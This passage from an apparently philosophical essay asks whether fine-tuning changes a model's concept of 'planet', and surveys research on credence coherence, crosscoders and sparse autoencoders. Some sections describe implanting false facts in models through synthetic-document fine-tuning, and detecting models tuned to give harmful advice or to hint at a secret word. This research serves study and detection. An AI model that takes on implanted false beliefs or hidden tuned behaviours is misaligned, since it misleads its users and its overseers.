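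Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked a consequence of this formula. For two rival claims *c₁* and *c₂* and a piece of evidence *x*, Bayes' theorem requires that

P(*c₁*|*x*) / P(*c₂*|*x*) = [P(*x*|*c₁*) / P(*x*|*c₂*)] × [P(*c₁*) / P(*c₂*)].

In one of their examples, *x* is the remark "I prefer reading social observers", and the rival claims are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen and that it is William Shakespeare. For 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation, they obtained each probability from a separate run of the model and compared the change in the odds with the change the theorem predicts.

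For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual changes (in log-odds) was 0.74, and the odds moved in the right direction 75 per cent of the time. But they moved too little, with a slope of 0.46 where a perfect reasoner's would be 1. At that rate, a remark that should multiply the odds on Austen by ten would multiply them by about 2.9. Every model tested had a slope below 1, though larger models generally came closer. All the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters and no training after the initial stage, so these figures may not apply to current assistants.

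Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability:

P(*X*) = Σ P(*z*) × P(*X*|*z*), summed over the possible values of *z*.

In one kind of question, the model reads the track record of a news source that may be careful or careless. In separate conversations, Potash asked how probable the source's claim was, how probable it was that the source was careful, and how probable the claim would be if the source were careful and if it were careless. Jeffrey's rule relates these probabilities.

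GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values calculated from its other answers by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The average gap for the other five models ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent. All seven did well when the question stated every probability and only required a calculation. They did worse when a claim combined several reports and the question gave only verbal hints such as "usually". On those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80, or about 19 points near 50 per cent. Questions about unfamiliar bodies in the solar system are more like those questions than like the calculations. Models that used more reasoning were no more coherent.

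A model's credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum for Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.29 when the researchers used the probability of the first token of its reply, and by 0.12 when they used the probability it stated. The apparent incoherence was more than twice as large with the first method as with the second. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) extracted probabilities from models' internal states that were more coherent than the ones the models reported. The extraction method imposes probability rules, so some of this coherence is built in. But the extracted values were also close to the true probabilities, which the rules alone wouldn't guarantee.

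In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the incoherence of a model's stock return forecasts by how much a bettor could be sure of winning against them. Irrelevant details could increase this guaranteed profit tenfold. This makes E harder to write, because we wanted to add details from the training texts until the original model's credence stopped changing, but each irrelevant detail may make the credence less reliable.

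### How much does rewording matter?

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet models for the probability that a fixed answer was true, using paraphrases of the same prompt. The probabilities changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9 per cent of them moved by at least 0.2. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of a request for confidence on 100 questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet.

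Changes of this size could hardly produce the gap between 0.92 and 0.07 in the Pluto example. But over 200 sentences, we should expect rewording alone to move 8 to 18 credences by 0.2 or more. Borderline cases will probably move the most. If a new wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a credence of 0.95 rises only to 0.97, but a credence of 0.50 rises to 0.62.

The order of the evidence may matter more than its wording. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases were largely harmless but did not find the same for changes in order. If E has several sentences, we should therefore try them in more than one order.

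A method can also give stable credences because it barely responds to what a claim means. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the results of nearly all methods of estimating confidence changed very little when researchers reworded a question, but also when they replaced the answer with one that had a different meaning. Before using a method on "Pluto is a planet", we should check that it gives a low credence for "The Sun is a planet".

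### A fact in training and the same fact in context

In 2024, Hase and colleagues compared an edited network with a Bayesian reasoner and found that the edits did not spread correctly to related claims. But the network was also incoherent before the edits. Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation were inconsistent by 0.22 on average before the edits and 0.23 after them, so anyone who measured only the edited network might have attributed the inconsistency to the edits. Hase and colleagues noted that an edit may fail to spread because the editing method is at fault, because the network cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or because it is imitating the people who wrote its training text. The credence test adds a fourth possible explanation, conceptual change.

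Later work compared training with context directly, using much larger models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either as fine-tuning data or in its context. Some facts described fictional celebrities in one order only, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model could nearly always pick the right name from the description when the facts were in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning on them.

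Suppose S is "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", and E is the same fact in the original order, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The original model's credence in S given E would be close to 1, while the tuned model's credence in S might be very low. The updating test would show a large mismatch, although nobody would conclude that "director" had changed its meaning.

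The difference was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words to replace the names of 110 categories of animals and objects and the names of their properties. A model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to infer that gruds are rony. The model made some of these inferences correctly after fine-tuning, but it still did better with the facts in context. Neither method worked well when the only fact the training texts gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to. The nonsense words may have made all these tasks harder, and the researchers used only one main model, which is now old.

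Fine-tuning improved a lot when researchers first had a model work out consequences of the facts in context, then added those consequences to the training texts. An experimenter could do the same with Set A, as long as the additions didn't include the test sentences.

Poor generalisation produces false mismatches in the updating version of the Pluto test, because only the original model has E in its context. In the other version, both models read a description of an unnamed icy body in context. If the B model has learned to reject "Pluto is a planet" but doesn't apply the new definition to the unnamed body, both models will call that body a planet, and the test will show no change. This may well be the right result, since a model that rejects one sentence and classifies everything else as before has probably kept its old concept.

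### How firmly does a model hold an implanted fact?

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in language models by stating them in a prompt, editing the weights directly, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Direct editing worked poorly. Both prompted and fine-tuned models used most of the facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against a fact over four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones usually defended it.

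The prompted models' behavior is not a failure for our purposes, because someone who supposes that Pluto never existed doesn't have to believe it or defend it against objections. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, similarly found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. But we should put the questions to both Pluto models neutrally, because if we challenged them, the original might abandon E and return to a credence of 0.95, while the A model stayed at 0.05.

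Some fine-tuned models have no stable credence even then. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe in an inverse-cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so its credence depends on the task.

Probes don't settle what such models believe. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, except the most implausible ones. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Even a successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieves the fact, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text and the probe may have picked up traces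 of that.

Sutradhar and Roger found that fine-tuning models on a single false fact damaged their ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no such damage. This side effect would be a particular problem for Set A, because a model trained on thousands of reports that Pluto does not exist might also assign a lower credence to Neptune's existence. If it then rejected "Neptune is a planet", the updating test would show a mismatch even though "planet" still meant the same.

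### A control for false alarms

Mismatches due to incoherence, rewording and poor generalisation will look like conceptual change unless we first measure how often they occur without it. For Set B, we could do this as follows:

1. Put every test question to the original model in several wordings, and record how much its credences vary and how badly they break the probability rules.
2. Fine-tune a control copy on texts that report new facts but use "planet" as before, such as textbooks with slightly different figures for the planets' masses. The texts should match Set B in number, length, style and plausibility.
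3. Test the B model and the control copy on sentences that contain "planet" and on comparable sentences that don't, with an E that fits each training set.
4. Compare the rates of mismatch.

Potash's method of separating noise from lasting incoherence can be adapted for the comparison. For each sentence, we take the tuned model's log-odds minus the log-odds that the original model gives on the same supposition, in each of three wordings. Let *d̄* be the average difference for a sentence, and *σ²* the variance between wordings, averaged over all sentences. An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so we estimate the lasting mismatch as

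√(mean of *d̄²* − *σ²*/3).

If the mean of *d̄²* is 0.20 and *σ* is 0.6, the apparent mismatch is √0.20, or 0.45, but the lasting mismatch is √(0.20 − 0.12), or 0.28. In Potash's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average incoherence of 0.26, but the lasting part was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM. (The lasting part can exceed the average because it gives more weight to large errors.) Rephrasing the questions and averaging the answers would remove much of GLM's error but less of Gemini's.

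Here are some invented rates of mismatch for the final step:

| | Sentences with "planet" | Comparable sentences without it |
|---|---|---|
| B model | 62% | 22% |
| Control copy | 20% | 18% |

The B model has 40 percentage points more mismatches on sentences with "planet". The control copy has 2 points more, which suggests that these sentences are slightly more error-prone after any fine-tuning. We can attribute the remaining 38 points to the content of Set B. If the control copy had shown 55 and 20 per cent, only 5 points would remain, and we would have little reason to think "planet" had changed.

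We assumed earlier that a strict pattern of mismatches would appear for only 2 per cent of unchanged words, which gave a word with the pattern a 77 per cent chance of having changed. The control also lets us replace the 2 per cent figure with a measurement, because the control texts leave many words unchanged and we can count how often the pattern appears for those words. If it appears for 10 per cent of them and our other figures stay the same, the chance that a word with the pattern has changed falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent.

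We also need to know that the test can detect a real change. We could fine-tune another copy on a new definition of an unrelated word, such as "peninsula", and see whether the test detects the change. If it doesn't, we can learn very little from a match for "planet".

We have to judge which control texts change facts and leave usage alone, and a follower of Quine would object that this assumes the distinction we are testing for. The judgment is easy for a new figure for Neptune's mass, which gives nobody a reason to redefine "planet". The remaining 38 points are harder to interpret, because the control doesn't rule out that Set B changed the model's beliefs about icy bodies. We would still need the further questions about those bodies to check this.

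## Can a feature be matched before and after fine-tuning?

The credence test uses only a model's answers. Researchers can also look for the internal state that carries a concept in both the original model and the fine-tuned model, and try to match the two. Current methods match most such states across fine-tuning, but they can make an old feature look new, and two runs of the same method can produce different lists of features. Before these methods existed, philosophers argued about whether such comparisons make sense.

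### Positions in activation space

When a network learns to sort faces or colours, inputs of the same kind come to produce activations that lie close together. From the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is the region of activation space these activations occupy. He held that two networks have similar concepts if the regions have similar positions.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the activation spaces of two networks have no common axes. An activation of (0.9, 0.2) marks the same position in both networks only if each number measures the same thing in both. To establish this, we would have to show that the corresponding axes have the same content, but sameness of content is what Churchland's theory was supposed to explain. The networks may also have different numbers of units, and then we can't even pair their axes one to one.

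The philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell answered this objection in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They proposed comparing the distances between points within each network, which doesn't require any pairing of axes. We give both networks the same inputs, calculate the distance between every two activations in each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Here is an invented example with three inputs:

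| | Venus | Neptune | The Sun | Venus–Neptune | Venus–Sun | Neptune–Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (two units) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Network 2 (three units) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Network 3 (two units) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Networks 1 and 2 have different numbers of units, but their distances are the same, so the correlation is 1. The correlation between networks 1 and 3 is −0.5. Venus is closer to Neptune than to the Sun in network 1, but closer to the Sun in network 3. Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to networks trained to classify colours. The networks had different numbers of hidden units and received the colours in different numerical codes, but they arranged the colours in similar ways.

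Churchland welcomed this answer. It shows that we can compare two spaces without common axes, but not that matching arrangements have the same content. It is also poorly suited to studying a single concept. A hundred inputs give 4,950 distances, of which only 99 involve any one input. If fine-tuning moved only the representation of a sentence about Pluto, the correlation would hardly change.

To follow a concept through fine-tuning, we need better axes than the model's units. A model and its fine-tuned copy have the same units, so in one sense they share axes, but single units are a poor guide to concepts, and the directions that carry concepts can rotate during further training.

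### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers call the items in the dictionary latents or features. We call them entries, because we use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents, and an entry may not correspond to one.

Let *x* be an activation. The encoder gives each entry *i* its own activation,

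*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ · x* + *bᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is a list of weights, *bᵢ* is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its activation, to get an approximation of *x*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢ*.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most entries inactive. In the older method, it does so by minimising

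‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖.

The second term, the L1 penalty, makes every active entry costly, and λ sets how costly.

Suppose one entry has the direction (1, 0) and is active on text about planets, and another has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and is active on text about ice. For a sentence about an icy planet, the model's activation might be (2.6, 0.8), which is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder would then give the planet entry an activation of 2 and the ice entry 1. Real dictionaries are much larger. One for Google's Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 numbers, with about 100 entries active at a time. To label an entry, researchers read the texts that activate it most.

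If we trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the tuned model, the entries in the two dictionaries would not correspond to one another. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) note in *Crosscoding Through Time* that dictionaries learned separately in this way can't be compared directly.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations that the two models produce for the same text and calculates a single activation for each entry:

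*fᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ*ᵇᵃˢᵉ · *x*ᵇᵃˢᵉ + *eᵢ*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ · *x*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ + *bᵢ*).

It then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own decoder vectors, *dᵢ*ᵇᵃˢᵉ and *dᵢ*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ, so no separate matching step is needed. If the direction for planets rotates during fine-tuning, one entry can still represent planets in both models, and comparing its two vectors shows how far the direction has moved.

If only one model uses a feature, the other model's vector should shrink towards zero, because it doesn't help to reconstruct anything. Researchers measure this with the ratio

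‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ / (‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖*d*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ‖).

| Entry | Base vector | Tuned vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Base-only | (1, 0) | (0.04, 0) | 0.96 |
| Tuned-only | (0.04, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.04 |
| Equal lengths, different directions | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

In the last row, the two vectors are at right angles, but the ratio is the same as for the first entry. The ratio compares only the vectors' lengths, so we also need their cosine similarity to compare their directions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and counted an entry as shared if the shorter vector was at least four-fifths as long as the other. In the paper's better crosscoder, only 61 per cent of the shared entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the other 39 per cent, the two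 directions were about 26 degrees or more apart.

A rotated direction can still carry the same content, so the result doesn't mean that 39 per cent of the features had changed. But the ratio alone would not have shown the movement.

### How an old feature can look new

The Anthropic researchers who introduced crosscoders in 2024 found entries whose vectors for the base model were close to zero, and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the corresponding concepts. Minder and his co-authors showed that the L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder can produce such entries even when the base model has the feature.

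The penalty on vector length can make a shared feature look new by shrinking its base-model vector to zero. Suppose an entry has an activation of 1 whenever its feature is present, the feature has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. For a feature of strength *s*, training minimises (*s* − *d*)² + 0.8*d*, where *d* is the vector length. The minimum is at *d* = *s* − 0.4, so the tuned vector has length 0.6 and the base vector has length 0. The ratio of base length to total length is therefore 0, as if the feature were entirely new, although the true strengths would give 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.29. The missing part of the base model's activation becomes part of the reconstruction error.

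The penalty can also fail to discourage duplicates. Suppose an entry with two vectors of length 1 has an activation of 2, so its penalty is λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. The crosscoder could replace it with a base-only entry and a tuned-only entry that are always active together. Their combined penalty is λ × [2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1)], which is also 4λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore doesn't favour the single shared entry, which would show that the feature had survived.

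Minder and colleagues find such cases with a method they call Latent Scaling. They take the tuned vector of a supposedly new entry and find the number β for which β*f*(*x*)*d*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the tuned model, then divide the base model's β by the tuned model's. In a simple case, β is the feature's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the entry is active. If the feature has the same strength in both models but is always present in the tuned model and present 80 per cent of the time in the base model, the ratio is 0.8, and the feature is clearly not new. Applying the method separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows whether duplication or shrinkage made the entry look new.

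They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on vector length. It keeps only the most active entries in each batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per text, and sets the rest to zero. A pair of duplicates takes up two of these places where a shared entry takes up one, so training now favors the shared entry. The results, shown in the table below, were very different. An entry counts as tuned-only if its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its tuned vector, and as false if Latent Scaling gives a result above 0.6.

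| Change studied | L1: tuned-only entries | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only entries | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

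At least half of the features that looked new with the L1 penalty were therefore already present before fine-tuning, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share was just under half. Many of the features found with BatchTopK had a clear interpretation. One was much more active on "When were you scared?", addressed to the model, than on "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of harmful request.

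The researchers also tested whether these entries affect what the model writes. They added groups of entries to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. For the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK entries with the most lopsided vectors closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 penalty, the more lopsided entries closed no more of the gap than the rest.

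Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. So if we find no entry for a feature, we can't conclude that the model lacks it.

### The same direction with different uses

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different inputs. The same problem arises in the Pluto example if the original model and the B model share the planet direction but only the original activates it for Pluto. A crosscoder gives each entry a single activation for both models, so one entry can't describe this. The best dictionary would contain a shared entry for Venus, Neptune and the other planets, and a base-only entry with the same direction that is active for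 Pluto. If we looked only at the second entry, we would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed a feature, when it had only stopped the planet direction from activating for Pluto.

The base and chat models sometimes seem to encode something in the same way but use it in different contexts. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 109 pairs of a base-only and a chat-only entry whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were ordinary duplicates, but in 60 per cent of them the two entries were active mainly in different contexts.

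We could partly get around the problem by applying Latent Scaling to selected texts. For sentences about Neptune, the planet direction might have a β of 1 in both the original and the B model, while for sentences about Pluto its β might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. This would show that the direction had survived and that its use had changed, but not why, since the A model might well give the same figures.

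### Narrow fine-tuning

The BatchTopK crosscoders found no tuned-only entries after the medical and reasoning training. There may have been few new features to find, but the method is also biased against tuned-only entries. Suppose a shared entry would reduce the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a tuned-only entry would reduce it by 1.0 in one. Training would favor the shared entry because it reduces the total error by 1.2. Fine-tuning on a single subject usually causes small and infrequent changes in the activations, so the crosscoder rarely learns tuned-only entries for them.

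Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to look for such differences. They set aside 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and required the remaining entries to predict the difference between the two models' activations, by adding the term

‖(*x*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ − *x*ᵇᵃˢᵉ) − Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*dᵢ*ᵗᵘⁿᵉᵈ − *dᵢ*ᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the entries outside the shared part. To make the differences larger, they had each model write replies to the same general prompts, and ran all the replies through both models.

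They tried Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, including a wrong oven temperature for cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to hint at a secret word without saying it, or to prefer cats. For each model, they examined the three entries with the most lopsided vectors, and counted a success if at least one changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and was most active on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models, and the best rival crosscoder for six.

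One of their results makes "tuned-only" a misleading name. When they added the cake entry's vector to the *base* model's activations, the model endorsed the false oven temperature, which it normally rejected. So the base model's later layers could already use that direction. Fine-tuning had made the model activate it, and may not have created anything new. If we found a tuned-only entry for "has cleared its neighbourhood" in the B model, we should therefore add its vector to the original model's activations before calling it a new concept.

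A method that searches so hard for differences might report some that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. All the ratios lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the entries had a systematic effect. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations for the same text. A harder test would use the control copy from our credence test, which has learned new facts but no new definition of "planet". If a crosscoder finds a base-only planet entry for the control copy as well as for the B model, we can't attribute that entry to the new definition.

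Narrow fine-tuning can also be too easy to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and others used no dictionary. They took the average difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random text and added it to the tuned model's activations as it generated text. The output resembled the fine-tuning data. The random text was unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning, so the training had left a bias that was present almost everywhere.

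They suspect that this bias comes from overfitting, because it largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They warn that narrowly tuned models may be unrealistic test cases for methods intended for broader training, such as turning a base model into a chat model. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes were all on narrowly tuned models, so they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary update. The warning also applies to our example. If Set B contained only astronomy textbooks, the largest difference between the original and the B model might be a constant tendency towards textbook astronomy, present even in sentences about football. To see a change in one concept, we should mix Set B with ordinary web pages, as Slocum and colleagues did with their false documents.

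### Features over the course of training

We can also follow features through more than two versions of a model. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its initial training. They used Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They judged each entry by its effect on a task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", rather than by comparing vector lengths. To do this, they estimated how the model's preference for the right verb would change if the entry were set to zero, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the entry's total effect.

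In Pythia, an entry for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had almost no role at first and then became important, with shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. Early entries often responded to word fragments, such as the "ans" in "vans", and later ones to whole grammatical categories. New entries continued to appear after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the features are stable.

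Some of these histories are hard to reconcile with strict identity. An entry for the fragment "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. It seems to have disappeared and come back, although it may have been there all the time without affecting verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared entries replaced separate ones for similar words in different languages. If two features merge, the resulting feature can't be identical to both. The crosscoder describes these changes well, but it doesn't determine which of them a concept survives. The researchers warn that it would be easy to mistake such entries for stable or humanlike concepts.

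Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, ask how a network loses a feature when it learns one task after another. In their account, a feature's vector can become shorter, which they call fading, or it can rotate. A rotation does damage if it brings the vector closer to those of other features. They measure how much of the space a feature has to itself by

*Cᵢ* = (*φᵢ · φᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*φᵢ · φⱼ*)²,

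where *φᵢ* is the feature's vector and the sum covers all the features in the layer, including *i*. If there are two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, *C* is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, for each. If one rotates until the angle is 30 degrees, *C* falls to 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 0.57, and later layers can no longer separate the two features as cleanly.

A feature can also keep its length and stay in the same space but become useless, because later layers still read it along the old direction. Suppose a later layer reads a feature along (1, 0), and the feature's vector, of length 1, rotates 60 degrees away from that direction. The layer now detects the feature at half its former strength. The vehicle is intact, and we could restore the model's performance by adjusting the layer that reads it. Neither the ratio of vector lengths nor a fresh probe would reveal the problem, since both test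 only whether the feature is there.

Masip and colleagues trained a small image classifier on five pairs of categories, one after another, to see which of these occurs in practice. They followed its features with a crosscoder. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as the network learned new ones. They then built new readouts from the current directions of the important features. This restored accuracy on the first pair but helped only slightly with the others, so they concluded that most of the loss was due to fading. The experiment was small, and they call the results preliminary. One of the most important features they followed seemed to respond to the background of the pictures, so even a well-tracked feature may not represent the concept we meant to follow.

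### Reusing a dictionary and training it twice

If fine-tuning changes little, a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one version of a model should also work on the next. Tsatsos and Duan found that probes only sometimes do. Connor Kissane and others reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also reconstructed the activations of its chat version well, though an early Gemma model was an exception.

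Good reconstruction is a weak test of whether the labels still apply. Most of an activation has nothing to do with planets, so an old dictionary could reconstruct the B model's activations almost perfectly even if the planet entry now responded to different bodies. Before reusing a label, we should check which texts activate the entry in the new model.

A more basic problem is that two dictionaries trained on the *same* model from different random starting values may not contain the same entries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). When they retrained a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B from a different start, only 30 per cent of the entries appeared again. Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty matched each other better than those trained with a relative of BatchTopK.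 BatchTopK, which makes fewer old features look new, may therefore be less repeatable than the L1 penalty, although they tested autoencoders and not crosscoders.

Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionaries can agree much better if researchers choose the method carefully, and reported an average similarity of about 0.8 between matched entries. This average isn't directly comparable with the 30 per cent, which is the proportion of entries that passed a threshold. Masip and colleagues cite the same work as a reason for caution, and say they don't know how much their own conclusions depend on the particular crosscoder.

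Crosscoders for the same layer of the same two Gemma models can have very different numbers of chat-only entries, depending on the method. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. A smaller L1 crosscoder, which Kissane and others trained independently without chat-formatting markers, had 265. None of these figures can be taken as the number of concepts Gemma acquired in chat training.

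These differences limit what a comparison can show. Suppose we train one autoencoder on the original model and one on the B model, and 28 per cent of their entries match. If two autoencoders trained on the original model agree on only 30 per cent, fine-tuning may have changed almost nothing, despite the low match rate. A crosscoder avoids this comparison between dictionaries, but its entries may still depend on its random initialization.

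We should therefore train several crosscoders from different starts on the original and the B model, and several more on the original and the control copy. If a base-only entry for bodies like Pluto appears in nine of ten runs for the B model and in one of ten for the control copy, it is probably not due to chance or to fine-tuning in general, and we can attribute it to something in Set B.

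## Does a matched feature show that the concept is the same?

Suppose ten crosscoders all find a planet entry that the original model and the B model share, with nearly the same vector in both. This shows that a vehicle has survived, but the concept may still have changed if the B model now uses that direction differently. A model may also keep a concept even though no crosscoder finds a match, because other neurons now perform the same function.

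### An elephant made of attributes

In *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq gives an example in which old and new parts of one network represent an elephant in slightly different ways. He imagines a language model that represents a thousand animals in only fifty dimensions. Each dimension stands for an attribute, such as size or furriness, and the vector for an elephant is a weighted sum of the fifty attribute vectors. Some circuits, which are groups of connected units that do one job, read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute, for example to predict that a furry animal will cause trouble for people with allergies.

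Bushnaq argues that a model's features need not all fit into one dictionary. We can write the activation for "elephant" as one elephant vector or as a sum of fifty attribute vectors, but adding both gives twice the activation. A dictionary could include both at half strength, but then its entries would no longer have the values that the circuits use. Two dictionaries for the same model may therefore differ because each suits a different set of circuits.

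The commenter Adam Newgas objected that such a model has no fundamental notion of an elephant. He imagined fine-tuning it on which animals are worth a lot of points in Scrabble, which adds a new attribute. The new texts don't mention fear, so the old circuit for the fact that elephants are afraid of mice still checks for the old attributes, such as grey, big and mammal. Circuits that form during fine-tuning also check for a high Scrabble score. If we had labelled the old sum "elephant", it would be unclear which sum should have the label now. Newgas contrasted this with a model that has an elephant direction left over after we subtract all the attributes it has learned for elephants. Its old and new circuits would both read that direction.

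The two sums are hard to distinguish by their geometry. If all the attributes have equal weight and their vectors are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the sum of fifty and the sum of fifty-one is √(50/51), or about 0.99. A crosscoder would probably give both sums a single entry.

In his reply, Bushnaq agreed that a tool would be bad if it treated the two sums as the same feature. It should report two circuits that read related but distinct features. But he thought such circuits could arise in any model. Fine-tuning may add features too close to the elephant direction, and may then shift the elephant vector slightly to reduce the interference. New circuits would read the new direction while old ones still read the old one. He also did not see why it should matter whether the difference between the two directions is meaningful, as long as the tool can detect it.

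Bushnaq is right about detection, but whether the concept is the same depends on the kind of difference. A small rotation that reduces interference carries no information about elephants, whereas an added Scrabble attribute makes the new circuits sensitive to something that didn't affect the old ones. We would normally call an animal's Scrabble score a fact about its name, not part of being an elephant, yet the network stores it in the same way as "big" and "mammal". Nothing in the sum marks some attributes as part of the definition, so we can't use the sum to determine which inferences fix the concept. We can't use Newgas's leftover direction either, because fine-tuning could attach it to mammoths and every circuit would still read it.

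The B model may be in a similar position. Suppose the original model represents a planet as a sum of "orbits a star", "round" and "large", and Set B adds "has cleared its neighbourhood". Circuits that answer textbook questions may read the new sum, while an older circuit that links planets with Roman gods still reads the old one. Pluto fits the old sum completely but the new one only in part. The old concept would then survive in some circuits but not others, and we would have to say which circuits we meant.

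### Concepts that return after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed the neurons that seemed to carry a concept and tested whether others took over. They fine-tuned three small models to pick out names of people, places and other things in a text. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to location names differed from their responses to other words. They pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, then retrained each model on the same task.

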